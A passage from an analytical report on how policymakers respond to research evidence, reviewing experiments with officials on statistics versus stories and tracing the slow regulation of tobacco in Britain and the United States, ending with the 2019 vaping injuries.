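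However, Lee's message gave officials experts' conclusions but no estimate of any effect, so his results are better evidence that officials defer to experts than that they respond to measurements.

In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, researchers describe their experiment with 232 elected local officials. It comes closer to testing measurement because it varied the quality of the evidence. Each official saw strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws, and focused deterrence (a crime-reduction strategy). Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdotal report.

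Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. That is a large effect for a short message, although the article gives no margins of error. Conservative officials found the evidence on cash assistance less convincing than other officials did, even when it was strong. On rent control, they were more likely to find weak evidence convincing, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong.

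The two American experiments moved officials' views on rent control in opposite directions. Lee's summary of expert opinion shifted them towards the economists' sceptical position, while the strong research in the later experiment made them more favourable. The two messages may have concerned different effects of rent control, and both could be accurate. But if officials move towards whichever finding they are shown, whoever selects the findings has a lot of influence, and lobbyists could use the same openness to evidence that encourages researchers.

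Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, tested whether the change lasts. She surveyed 2,079 officials in American state and local education agencies about charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run and divide educators. The officials predicted how much charter schools would raise maths scores in an unnamed city, and on average they expected a gain of 0.03 standard deviations. Nakajima then randomly assigned them to four groups. One received no information, one received a prediction by other officials, and one received researchers' estimate of 0.25 standard deviations with its 95% interval. The fourth received the researchers' estimate with a short, plain explanation of how the researchers reached it.

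Officials who saw the researchers' estimate gave it about 35% of the weight at first, compared with 25% for the prediction by other officials. Six weeks later, the weight on the estimate had fallen to 7% without the explanation and 20% with it. At these weights, an official who began at the average of 0.03 would first move to about 0.11, then fall back to 0.05 without the explanation or 0.08 with it.

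| What officials saw | Weight on it at once | Weight after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimate alone | 35% | 7% |
| Researchers' estimate with a plain explanation | 34% | 20% |

A short explanation made no difference on the day but nearly tripled the change in belief that remained after six weeks. Most of the other experiments measured beliefs within minutes, so they may overstate how much officials retain. When Nakajima later asked officials what had informed their views, 35% of those who had received the explanation mentioned research, compared with 18% of those who had received no information.

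Their policy recommendations did not change. In the second survey, Nakajima asked officials to rank five education issues for their own agency and told them the agency would consider the answers. Officials who had seen the evidence did not rank charter schools detectably higher. This is consistent with officials changing their beliefs without changing their policy recommendations, but it is a weak test of that, because an official could come to believe that charter schools raise scores and still think her district has more urgent problems.

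*Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Niskanen Center, 2022) reports that state legislators became more likely to co-sponsor pending bills after the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed them on those bills. The effect also spread to legislators who shared an office with those he briefed. Co-sponsoring a bill is a public act, so the effect is harder to dismiss as politeness to a researcher. But a briefing contains much more than a number, and the legislators may have valued the attention or the political information as much as any estimate.

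In the same interview, Christian Fong, another political scientist, said that when legislators join a new committee in the middle of a term, the colleagues they usually work with start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. If legislators copy informed colleagues, a risk measurement may influence many votes by persuading only a few committee members.

### Unwelcome findings

Officials may find it harder to accept a finding that their own programme doesn't work. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) presented such a finding to 143 state officials, many of whom ran college savings plans or similar schemes. Several states pay families a small sum to open a college savings account. In a trial with the Illinois treasurer's office, they emailed 150,000 residents, offering each nothing, $10, $50 or $100 to open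 one. Over four weeks, the groups opened 0, 1, 11 and 9 accounts respectively.

Before learning any results, the officials forecast the outcome of a pilot. On average, they thought that 5% of people offered no money would open an account. That would have been about 94 out of 1,875 people, but only one did. Briscese and List then showed the pilot's results to a random half of the officials, who sharply lowered their forecasts for the full trial. When these officials divided an imaginary $100,000, they gave less to expanding the payments and more to new trials of other ideas.

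But they seemed less keen on experiments when Briscese and List asked for more than an opinion. Their average stated interest in attending a meeting about joint research with universities was 60%, compared with 67% in the control group. Only 4% clicked on links to learn about policy experiments, compared with 11%. Briscese and List interpret this as aversion to experiments after a disappointing result. The evidence for that is weak, because neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard and the second amounts to about five people. The officials' imaginary budgets also moved in the other direction.

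If the aversion is real, officials might accept one unwelcome risk measurement and then avoid commissioning another. Briscese and List (2026) have since published a plan for a second experiment, in which some officials will also learn why a disappointing study is reliable. If those officials still want fewer experiments, doubt about that study is unlikely to be the reason.

The clearest evidence of motivated reasoning comes from Denmark. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave politicians small tables comparing how satisfied people were with two providers of a service. Politicians were worse at reading a table when it favoured the kind of provider, public or private, that they disliked. Giving them more evidence made them rely on their prior attitudes even more, although the researchers had expected it to weaken the bias.

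This seems to conflict with Lee's findings, though different tasks may explain some of the difference. Lee's officials read a conclusion that experts had already drawn, while the Danish politicians had to interpret the figures themselves, which gave them more room to misread the figures in ways that suited their views. Privatisation may also matter more to a Danish politician's identity than GMO foods do to an American council member's. If the difference in tasks is the reason, officials should resist a risk estimate less when it comes with a plain statement of what it implies than when they are given a table of results, though they would then have to trust whoever wrote the statement.

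The source of a finding can also matter. Briscese and List cite a 2024 study by Garcia-Hombrados and colleagues, who found that politicians were more willing to adopt policies that had worked elsewhere when the research came from an ideologically aligned source. This can be rational, since an official may have good reason to think her opponents select their evidence. But two parties that disagree and trust different researchers can continue to disagree after reading the same studies.

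Bosetti and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment that did use a risk measurement. They asked policymakers and negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate summit how much the world would warm by 2100, then showed them a summary of forecasts from climate models. The officials revised their estimates towards the forecasts but gave them less weight than their own prior beliefs. They revised further when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range. A group of business students, who began with similar beliefs, ended up closer to the forecasts. The officials may have been more stubborn, or they may have already known the forecasts and so learned less from seeing them.

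### What the experiments can't show

Apart from the Paris experiment, officials in these studies mostly learn whether a policy works. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,713 American local policymakers, also examines how they weigh evidence when recommending whether to expand a policy. Learning that a hazard is larger than expected, by contrast, gives an official a problem without a solution. A mayor who learns that reminder letters work can simply send some, but one who learns that a local factory is causing cancer has to choose between sick residents and lost jobs, and may have strong reasons to hope that the estimate is wrong.

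The officials also heard no arguments from people who wanted them to reject the finding. In a dispute over a costly rule, lobbyists would question the researchers' method, and rival experts might present their own estimates. None of these experiments shows how much of the average official's change in belief would remain after a few months of such argument.

Participants were mostly local officials or agency staff who had chosen to answer a survey, and some came from workshops on evaluating policies. They were probably more interested in research than their colleagues were. They also usually answered in private and without political consequences, whereas a national legislator who changes position on a famous dispute may have to explain the change to party leaders, donors and journalists.

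Governments often fail to act on research even when they have paid for it. Linos, in a report for the US National Academies, cites a study in which American cities adopted only about 30% of the behavioural interventions they had tested. Some of the other 70% presumably deserved to be dropped, so that share overstates how often cities ignored good evidence. But the cities had chosen to run the tests themselves, unlike most officials who receive a risk estimate.

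Researchers may have no past cases from which to estimate the chance of a new kind of catastrophe, whereas they can count how many taxpayers respond to a letter. For the catastrophe, much of the uncertainty lies in the assumptions, and a confidence interval may not include it. An official who gives such an estimate only a third of the weight might be stubborn or might be right, and researchers can't tell which from an experiment unless they know how reliable the estimate is.

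A direct test would show a contested estimate to a random half of a national legislature, let industry reply, and compare votes a year later. Even with all 535 members of the US Congress taking part, the test could easily miss a modest effect. If 30% of members would have supported a rule anyway, it could reliably detect only an increase of at least about 11 or 12 percentage points, slightly more than the effect of the lecture on Brazilian mayors. The members would also talk to one another, as Zelizer's office mates evidently did, so the half not shown the estimate would soon hear about it.

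## Do stories persuade legislators more than statistics?

In most experiments that compare the two, legislators respond about as well to statistics as to stories. The clearest exception comes from Chile, where one patient's account of a hospital influenced politicians more than the hospital's complaint rate did. Based on Slovic's theory of numbing, we would expect many more results like that. But much of the research on single victims involves people giving a few dollars to charity, and other researchers failed to replicate two well-known donation experiments.

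A story can catch a legislator's attention, change her beliefs, or change her actions. The experiments mostly measure attention and beliefs, and sometimes what officials say they will do, but not how legislators vote.

### Emails about AI policy

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), Purdue University researchers Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. They sent each office one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. Each message also stressed either economic competition or ethics.

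Stories increased engagement by 34% over the plain description, and expert information increased it by 28%. If 10 of every 100 offices responded to the plain description, about 13 would respond to either of the others. About 2,400 offices received each kind of message, so at that response rate chance could easily produce the gap between stories and expert information. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party.

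Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar that Schiff and Schiff held for legislators that December. These actions measure attention. People usually click before they read the evidence, so a click is only a weak sign that the argument convinced anyone. One of the stories was about growing competition between the United States and China, which has no victim, and the expert information was general material about AI, so the study was not a pure comparison between a vivid case and a risk measurement.

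Offices engaged more in better-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. If this also holds for other new risks, legislators may pay the most attention to measurements before their state has passed a law on the risk.

Danish politicians showed no aversion to statistics either. Before the 2021 local elections, researchers at Aarhus University emailed more than 6,000 candidates and offered them a report on schools or climate change. They told some candidates that the report covered "numbers and statistics" and others that it covered public opinion, rival parties or the media. When the report offered statistics, 26.9% of candidates opened it, about 3.7 percentage points more than when it offered media coverage. Candidates may have felt that they already knew the news. The researchers had expected statistics to attract the least interest.

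In a trial by Purtle and colleagues, including local economic evidence in material about behavioural health made state legislators more likely to engage with it, but only if they were Democrats (cited in Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024, *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*).

### Briefs on cancer and obesity

Brownson and colleagues (2011) came a little closer to measuring action by asking officials whether they would use what they had read. They sent policy briefs on breast cancer screening to legislators, legislative staff and executive-branch administrators in six American states. The briefs featured either percentages or two personal stories, with either state-level or local data. The systematic review *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* gives the average ratings for the state-level briefs on a scale from 1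 to 5, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Reader | Likely to use the data brief | Likely to use the story brief |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 4.1 (3.6 to 4.6) | 3.1 (2.6 to 3.6) |
| Legislative staff | 2.5 (2.0 to 3.0) | 3.4 (3.0 to 3.9) |

Legislators preferred the data briefs, while their staff preferred the story briefs, even though staff are the ones who check claims. The review reports no such preference among administrators, and across all readers the two kinds of brief scored almost the same.

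The experiment is thin evidence that advocates should send stories to legislative staff and statistics to legislators. Only 35% of the people invited took part, 291 in all, or an average of about 24 for each combination of job and brief. Every brief also included statistics on uninsured women and on deaths from breast cancer, so the experiment compared statistics alone with a mixture of statistics and stories.

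A later trial by some of the same researchers did not find that officials were clearly more likely to use any one kind of brief. Dodson and colleagues showed each of 331 local elected officials one of four briefs on zoning and obesity. The first was a conventional summary. The second told the stories of two people, one living in an area zoned only for single-family homes and the other in a mixed neighbourhood. The third explained risks with simple figures and graphics, and the fourth combined these with stories.

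About 37% of those who read the story said they were likely to use it, compared with 43% for the conventional summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only 32% thought the story gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 59% for the summary, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The story may have affected more readers emotionally (39% against 26%), although this difference was not statistically significant.

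These officials were predicting their own behaviour, and politicians have a reason to say they prefer evidence. More than 95% of those invited did not finish the survey, so those who did were probably more interested in research than most officials. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, another systematic review, mentions two other studies in which testimonial or descriptive evidence was as effective as data, particularly when it concerned groups that people sympathise with.

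### One patient's story

Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, tested how politicians responded to evidence rather than asking which kind they preferred. About 300 elected officials in Chile, from local councillors to members of Congress, read a few sentences about a public hospital and rated its service from 1 to 10. In one version, a patient called Jorge said staff had treated him badly and he would never go back, while the hospital reported that about 1% of users complained. In the other, Jorge was delighted with his treatment, but about 20% of users complained.

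Politicians gave an average score of 4.3 to the hospital with few complaints and 6.8 to the hospital with many. This is hard to defend statistically, because if the 1% came from 1,000 patients, adding Jorge's complaint would raise it only to 1.1% (11 out of 1,001). Ordinary Chileans reacted similarly in a survey of 1,325 people, so political experience seems to offer little protection against being swayed by a single case.

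The experiment can't establish Cruz's conclusion that politicians ignore statistics, because the story and the complaint rate changed together and in opposite directions. The gap of 2.5 points is therefore the effect of the story minus the effect of the statistic. The story might have had an effect of 2.5 points and the statistic none, or the effects might have been 4.5 and 2 points. Politicians may also suspect that most unhappy patients never complain, so a well-measured death rate might have done better against Jorge's story.

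Stories also seem easier to remember. Cruz told some politicians about one man's bad experience with the tax service and told others what percentage of users complained about it. After some unrelated questions, the politicians wrote down what they could recall, and coders scored their answers from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.79 for the man's experience and 0.59 for the percentage.

Stories may also influence beliefs for longer than statistics do. According to Cruz, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) found that the effect of a statistic on beliefs fell by 73% within a day, while the effect of a story fell by 32%. Legislators often hear evidence weeks before they vote, so how long the effect lasts could matter more than their first impression. Researchers may be able to make a statistic's effect last longer without a victim's story, since Nakajima's plain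 explanation helped school officials retain a statistic for six weeks.

In Cruz's third experiment, politicians chose between newspaper articles on wildfires and droughts. About 80% picked the article on droughts, whether its headline quoted the people affected or described the general problem. As with the AI emails, stories did not clearly attract more attention.

### Donations to a hungry child

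People tend to give more to one specific person than to many anonymous ones, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. In the first experiment, those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced starvation, gave an average of $2.83, while those who read about food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries gave $1.17.

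After a short lesson on the effect, people gave more consistently but less generously. They gave only $1.36 to Rokia, and their donations for the statistical victims hardly changed. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. If legislators were like these donors, an advocate would weaken a victim's story by adding a death toll.

Small and colleagues think that careful calculation suppresses sympathy for a single victim without creating any for statistical victims. To test this, they had some people do arithmetic problems and others answer questions about their feelings before deciding how much to give. The arithmetic group gave less than the other group to Rokia, the single victim, but no less to the statistical victims.

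Lee and Feeley (2016) found a much weaker effect. Across 41 studies, the average correlation between seeing an identifiable victim and helping was 0.05. At that size, there is only about a 53% chance that a random person who saw the victim would give more than a random person who did not. The effect was reliable mainly under favourable conditions, such as when a photograph showed a poor child who bore little responsibility for being poor.

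Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated Small and colleagues' research and found no support for the effect. The kind of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in responses (the confidence interval ended at 0.3%), compared with about 6% in the original first experiment. Lee and Feeley's correlation corresponds to about 0.25%, which is within that interval, so a tiny effect could still exist.

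In *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), Kogut and Ritov found that identifying a victim increased contributions if there was only one victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024). Their participants were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

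Unlike the failed replications, *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, suggests that people help less as the group of victims grows. But journals have tended to favour experiments that find an effect, so the meta-analysis may overstate this one. The failed replications still weaken Slovic's suspicion that compassion is greatest for a single victim, though they matter less for his broader claim that large numbers arouse little feeling.

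### When anecdotes win

The subject may determine whether anecdotes or statistics persuade people more. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers on persuasion. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, for example because the threat was severe, the issue was health, or the outcome affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was not health, or the outcome affected other people.

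Legislators often face decisions where one condition favours anecdotes and another favours statistics. Breast cancer is a severe threat to health, which should favour anecdotes, but a legislator is mostly deciding for other people, which should favour statistics. The legislators in Brownson's experiment preferred the statistics, but one small experiment can't show which condition usually matters more.

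Preferring an anecdote can also be rational. Bardhi and Bobkova (2026), in *Anecdotes or Statistics?*, present a mathematical model in which an anecdote is a better choice than a statistic if a proposal needs only a narrow consensus. Suppose a bill on polluted wells depends on one senator. A national poisoning rate averages her state with 49 others, so she may learn more about her voters from a single case in her own state. When the evidence can cover a group of any size, the best choice in the model is a "local statistic", which covers somewhat more people than the smallest winning coalition.

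In the survey by Dodson and colleagues, 92% of officials rated data on their own area as important or very important in choosing what to work on, the same share as for constituents' needs and opinions. A researcher with only a national estimate could probably make it more useful by breaking it down by district, if the samples are large enough.

### From stories to votes

Researchers can measure whether policymakers act, but it takes longer than counting clicks. Dobbins and colleagues (2009), whose trial is in the same systematic review as Brownson's experiment, counted the policies and programmes on children's weight in Canadian public health departments. Departments that received tailored messages summarising research added an average of 1.67 policies and programmes, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 2.97. Puzzlingly, departments that received the messages and also had a specialist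 to help them use research showed no increase. The trial compared ways of delivering research and did not compare stories with statistics.

In field experiments in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate citizen advocate or a professional lobbyist did. If trust in the messenger matters this much, a dry estimate from a trusted colleague could have more effect than a moving story from a stranger.

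A better test would build on Zelizer's briefings. Before a bill comes up, researchers could give some legislators a victim's story and others a risk estimate, then compare how many in each group co-sponsor the bill. Stories might also change laws through public pressure, which this experiment couldn't measure because only legislators would be shown the story. A legislator who is unmoved by a story in her inbox may still be afraid to vote against the victim's family once voters have seen them on television. Kuran and Sunstein describe a similar fear among officials after the Flight 800 crash.

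## Tobacco: strong evidence in the 1950s, regulation over decades

In June 1957 a junior British health minister told the House of Commons that, according to the government's medical advisers, smoking had caused a major part of the great rise in lung cancer among men. Cigarette packets in Britain did not carry a health warning until 1971, and people in England could smoke in pubs until 2007. Ministers' private papers suggest that many of them accepted the finding fairly early, and that most of the delay came afterwards. The delay alone would suggest that measurements do not persuade policymakers, since few hazards are as large or as well measured as smoking.

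### How researchers measured the risk

German researchers found in 1939 and 1943 that most lung cancer patients smoked, but scientists writing in English rarely cited them until much later, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. In 1950 Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published larger case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Doll and Hill's paper, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), reports that only 1.3% of Wynder and Graham's 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of other male hospital patients of the same ages.

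Relative risk is the risk among people exposed to something, divided by the risk among people who are not. If 10 in every 1,000 smokers get a disease and 1 in every 1,000 non-smokers does, the relative risk is 10. A case-control study can't give this directly, because the researchers choose how many sick people to include. They calculate an odds ratio instead, which is close to the relative risk when the disease is rare. From the American figures it is

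(98.7 / 1.3) / (85.4 / 14.6) ≈ 13.

There were about 76 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with lung cancer, and only about six among the other patients.

Sick people may misremember how much they smoked, so Doll and Hill next questioned people who were mostly well and followed them over time. In November 1951, 34,439 male British doctors reported their smoking habits, and Doll, Peto and colleagues were still reporting on their deaths in 2005, in *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking*. *The effect of smoking on lung cancer* reports that the relative risk of lung cancer was about 8 at the 20-year follow-up and above 14 after 40 years.

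In 1964 an expert committee advising the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, combined seven such studies, covering 1,123,000 men, in its report *Smoking and Health*. At the non-smokers' death rate, about 170 of the cigarette smokers would have died of lung cancer. In fact 1,833 did, a relative risk of 10.8. The relative risk for coronary heart disease was only 1.7, but heart disease is so common that smokers had about 4,700 more deaths from it than expected, compared with about 1,700 more from lung cancer. A health minister should probably care more about the extra deaths than about the relative risk.

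The size of the relative risk mattered more in the argument over cause. Ronald Fisher, one of the century's leading statisticians, objected that correlation doesn't prove causation, and suggested that some people's genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The usual reply, which *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes, was that any hidden factor would have to be at least as strongly linked to lung cancer as cigarettes were, and that nobody had found one. If cigarettes were harmless, a gene could produce a relative risk of 10.8 only if it multiplied the risk of lung cancer at least 10.8 times and was at least 10.8 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

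Estimates of the lung cancer risk from smoking differed. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a combined odds ratio of 5.43 for 25 case-control studies (95% confidence interval 4.82 to 6.11). That narrow interval excludes the 10.8 from the studies that followed people over time. But no sensible policy depended on whether smoking multiplied the risk by five or by eleven, so a more precise estimate would have added little.

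### What British ministers knew

Cancer researchers and physicians were also slow to accept the finding, and their "great reluctance" surprised Doll (Thun 2005, *When truth is unwelcome*). Some officials had similar doubts. In 1953 the chief medical officer, Sir John Charles, asked for evidence that was not "purely statistical" (Virginia Berridge, *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*). Later that year a government panel found a "strong presumption" that smoking caused lung cancer. In February 1954 the health minister, Iain Macleod, chain-smoked through a press conference at which he announced that there was a link but promised no action.

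Two weeks before the announcement, Macleod had written to the Treasury that "the Welfare State and much else is based on tobacco smoking". Tobacco tax had supplied 16% of central government revenue in 1950. That July, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament, an MP asked Macleod to publish an American report on smoking and cancer. Macleod replied that the MP should "give up reading" if he was a heavy smoker and worried about cancer.

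Smoking was the last of seven items on the British Cabinet's agenda on 19 April 1956, according to a National Archives catalogue entry (1956). *Smoking?* (Brown, 2008) describes notes of a Cabinet discussion that year in which the new health minister, Robert Turton, said the "statistical picture is clear". Harold Macmillan, then chancellor of the exchequer, replied that smokers could expect to live to 73 and non-smokers to 74, and that in the Treasury's view the revenue outweighed this. Macmillan used a risk measurement, but his one-year difference was far too small. The study of British doctors eventually put the loss at about ten years.

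A better estimate of the risk might not have persuaded Macmillan. He wrote in his diary that if people really thought smoking would give them lung cancer, "it's the end of the Budget!" He seems to have worried less about whether the finding was true than about whether smokers would believe it.

In 1957 ministers influenced what the scientists published. The Medical Research Council, which funded Doll and Hill's work, had drafted a statement that blamed smoking for lung cancer but added that air pollution might cause up to 30% of cases. Parliament had just passed a Clean Air Act that critics thought too weak, and according to Berridge the government dreaded reopening that subject more than the smoking issue. A Cabinet committee asked the council to reconsider, and the published version gave pollution a "relatively minor" part. The ministers' interest in the change was political, but the committee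 also had a scientific reason for its request. Doll and Hill had found little difference in risk between non-smokers in London and in the countryside, so the change may have been right.

The government then told Parliament that every smoker would have to weigh the risks and "make up his or her own mind" (Hansard, 1957). It left local authorities to inform people. According to *Smoking and Health*, an early 1960s article in The Atlantic, those authorities spent £3,624 on educational material about smoking between 1956 and 1960, while the tobacco industry spent £38 million on advertising, more than 10,000 times as much.

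George Godber, the deputy chief medical officer, was frustrated with his own ministry and quietly encouraged the Royal College of Physicians to write a report that would put outside pressure on it. *Medicine and the Public* (Berridge, 2007) describes the 1962 press conference that launched the report. When a journalist remarked that the risk of lung cancer for heavy smokers aged 55 was only one in 23, the college's president asked whether he would fly with an airline if one in 23 of its planes crashed. The report's recommendations included higher taxes, limits on advertising, and restrictions on smoking in public places.

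Enoch Powell, the health minister, had read a draft and wanted to raise the tax on tobacco. He said a higher tax could cut smoking as much as the government liked and might raise more revenue, and he called health education without it "humbug". Officials argued that it would hurt the poor and damage tobacco-growing Rhodesia. The Treasury also opposed a plan to tax cigarettes more heavily than pipes and cigars. The government chose health education and voluntary limits on advertising instead. Lord Hailsham, who led the Cabinet committee, told the manufacturers that the government accepted the scientific case but did not want to cause "any catastrophic change in smoking habits".

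David Pollock, a former director of the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, called his history of these years *Denial and delay*. Berridge thinks this is too simple, because ministers were also worried about elections, personal freedom, and who would pay for health education. None of these concerns was doubt about the risk, and by 1962 such doubt seems to explain only a small part of the delay.

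To make the deaths from smoking vivid, one MP compared them to the Aberfan disaster of October 1966, when a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in a Welsh village and killed 144 people, mostly children. Seven weeks after the disaster, he told the Commons that lung cancer had since killed about 4,000 people in Britain, "more than an Aberfan disaster every other day" (Hansard, 1966). He wanted controls on cigarette advertising and on the coupons that came with cigarettes. In 1968 the minister Richard Crossman delayed a bill to ban the coupons because he thought it would lose votes, but in 1969 Parliament passed a law on the safety of waste heaps. This fits the view that vivid events drive policy, though vividness may not be the whole explanation, because the law on waste heaps, unlike a ban on coupons, took nothing away from millions of voters.

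### Congress and the cigarette companies

American cigarette companies campaigned harder against the evidence than British ones did, and their campaign is the classic case of manufactured doubt. In January 1954 they published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, calling the link between smoking and cancer unproven and promising to pay for research. Their research committee then funded scientists who looked for other causes of cancer, and their publicists kept telling journalists that the experts disagreed. In 1969 an executive at one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product".

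Historians disagree about how much of the doubt the companies manufactured. Allan Brandt has argued that American scientists agreed by the mid-1950s and that only the companies kept the controversy going, while Colin Talley and two colleagues think there was a real scientific dispute until the 1964 report. Brandt gave his account as a witness against the companies. Two of the three who disagree with him had worked for the industry's law firms, though they later withdrew their support for the industry's legal positions.

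The British companies mostly worked with the government. In 1954 they gave £250,000 for research, which ministers passed to the Medical Research Council. The companies had no say in how it was spent. When Clarence Little visited Britain for the American companies' research committee in 1956, he reported that his hosts didn't know which projects their money had paid for. Yet Britain put warnings on packets five years later than the United States. An industry can evidently benefit from a long delay without campaigning much against the science, provided that the government depends on the tax revenue it brings in and its customers vote.

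| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Large case-control study | 1950 | 1950 |
| Official scientific report names smoking as a cause of lung cancer | 1957 | 1964 |
| Warnings on packets | 1971 | 1966 |
| End of cigarette advertising on television | 1965 | 1971 |
| National ban on smoking in most indoor public places | 2006–07 | None |
| Generational sales ban | From 2027 | None nationally |

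*Smoking and Health* concluded that smoking was a big enough hazard to warrant "appropriate remedial action", without saying what that should be. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, soon ordered warnings on both packets and advertisements. Congress overrode it in 1965 with a law that required a mild caution on packets and barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. The law's stated purposes include protecting commerce and the national economy. The report probably led to a law within 18 months, but lobbyists and tobacco-state politicians had a lot of influence over its contents.

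The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising had a similar history. In 1967 the US broadcasting regulator ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials also had to give time to messages against smoking. The companies then became much more willing to leave television because the free messages would mostly disappear too, so the ban was partly a bargain, although it looks like a defeat for the industry.

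Leaked documents and lawsuits are another possible explanation for tobacco regulation, but they came too late to explain the early laws. Thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson became public in 1994 and helped American states that were suing over the cost of treating smokers. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and accept limits on their advertising. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public about the harm for decades. The documents showed what the companies had privately known, which probably made it harder for politicians to defend them. They added little to the estimates of risk, but the states needed those estimates for their lawsuits because it's hard to claim the cost of treating smokers' diseases without evidence that smoking causes them.

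### Second-hand smoke

The evidence that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer was weaker than the evidence on smoking itself, so if the strength of evidence determined regulation, governments should have been slower to act on it. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that second-hand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. It relied largely on studies of non-smoking women married to smokers, and put their relative risk at 1.19, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.35. If 100 in every 100,000 non-smoking women with non-smoking husbands got lung cancer, about 119 in every 100,000 with smoking husbands would.

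The argument that had answered Fisher doesn't work for a relative risk as small as 1.19. A hidden factor would have to be very powerful to produce a relative risk of 10.8, but a modest difference in diet could produce one of 1.19, and so could some smokers telling researchers they had never smoked. Critics also attacked the EPA for using a 90% confidence interval when most scientists use 95%. The EPA's figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 1.02 to 1.39. The lower end is still just above 1, so the choice of interval mattered less than the dispute might suggest.

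Tobacco companies and growers sued. In 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, William Osteen, threw out the lung cancer findings and ruled that the EPA had committed to a conclusion before doing the research. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2002 without deciding whether the science was sound. It ruled that the companies could not challenge the EPA's report in court because the report did not regulate anyone.

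Meanwhile, legislators were passing stronger laws to protect nonsmokers than they had ever passed to protect smokers. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces in 1994, and later in its bars. Ireland followed with a national ban in 2004, and England in 2007. Ministers in the 1950s would have thought such bans impossible.

The most likely reason is that second-hand smoke harms people who haven't chosen to smoke, so a small risk to bystanders may have had more political influence than a large risk to smokers. British ministers had defended inaction by saying that smoking was a personal decision, and that defence fails if a barman can get cancer from his customers' cigarettes. The estimate made smoking a matter of harm to others as well as personal choice, which is close to what Weiss meant by conceptual use.

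But people wanted these laws before anyone had measured the risk. In the 1957 debate after the government's statement, Hansard records one MP asking for notices against smoking in places of public assembly and another for a ban on smoking on public transport, because people disliked breathing other people's smoke. In early surveys, the British public saw smoking more as a nuisance than as a statistical risk. Minnesota restricted smoking in many public places in 1975, when there was hardly any evidence on lung cancer in non-smokers, and groups campaigning for non-smokers' rights won many local laws before the EPA reported. These campaigners could then use the EPA's number to support laws they already wanted.

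The risk estimate was not enough to produce a national rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed strict limits on workplace smoking in 1994 but withdrew the proposal in 2001 after years of opposition. Much of the progress came in states and cities, where tobacco companies had to fight many small campaigns at once.

### Vaping injuries in 2019

In the summer of 2019, American doctors began to see severe lung damage in young people who had recently vaped. By February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted about 2,800 cases that led to hospitalization or death, including 68 deaths. Smoking kills 68 Americans about every 90 minutes, based on the estimate of 400,000 deaths a year that Kuran and Sunstein cite.

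States acted within weeks, before anyone knew what was causing the injuries. On 4 September, Michigan's governor announced an emergency ban on flavoured nicotine vapes, and New York followed two weeks later. On 24 September, Massachusetts banned the sale of all vaping products, a measure planned to last four months.

The main cause turned out to be vitamin E acetate, an oil that illegal dealers used to dilute cannabis vaping liquid. CDC researchers found it in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people. About 82% of patients whose history was known had vaped cannabis products, while 14% reported using only nicotine. Michigan and New York had therefore banned mostly the wrong products. The Massachusetts ban covered legal cannabis vapes too, but most of the harm came from vapes that were already illegal.

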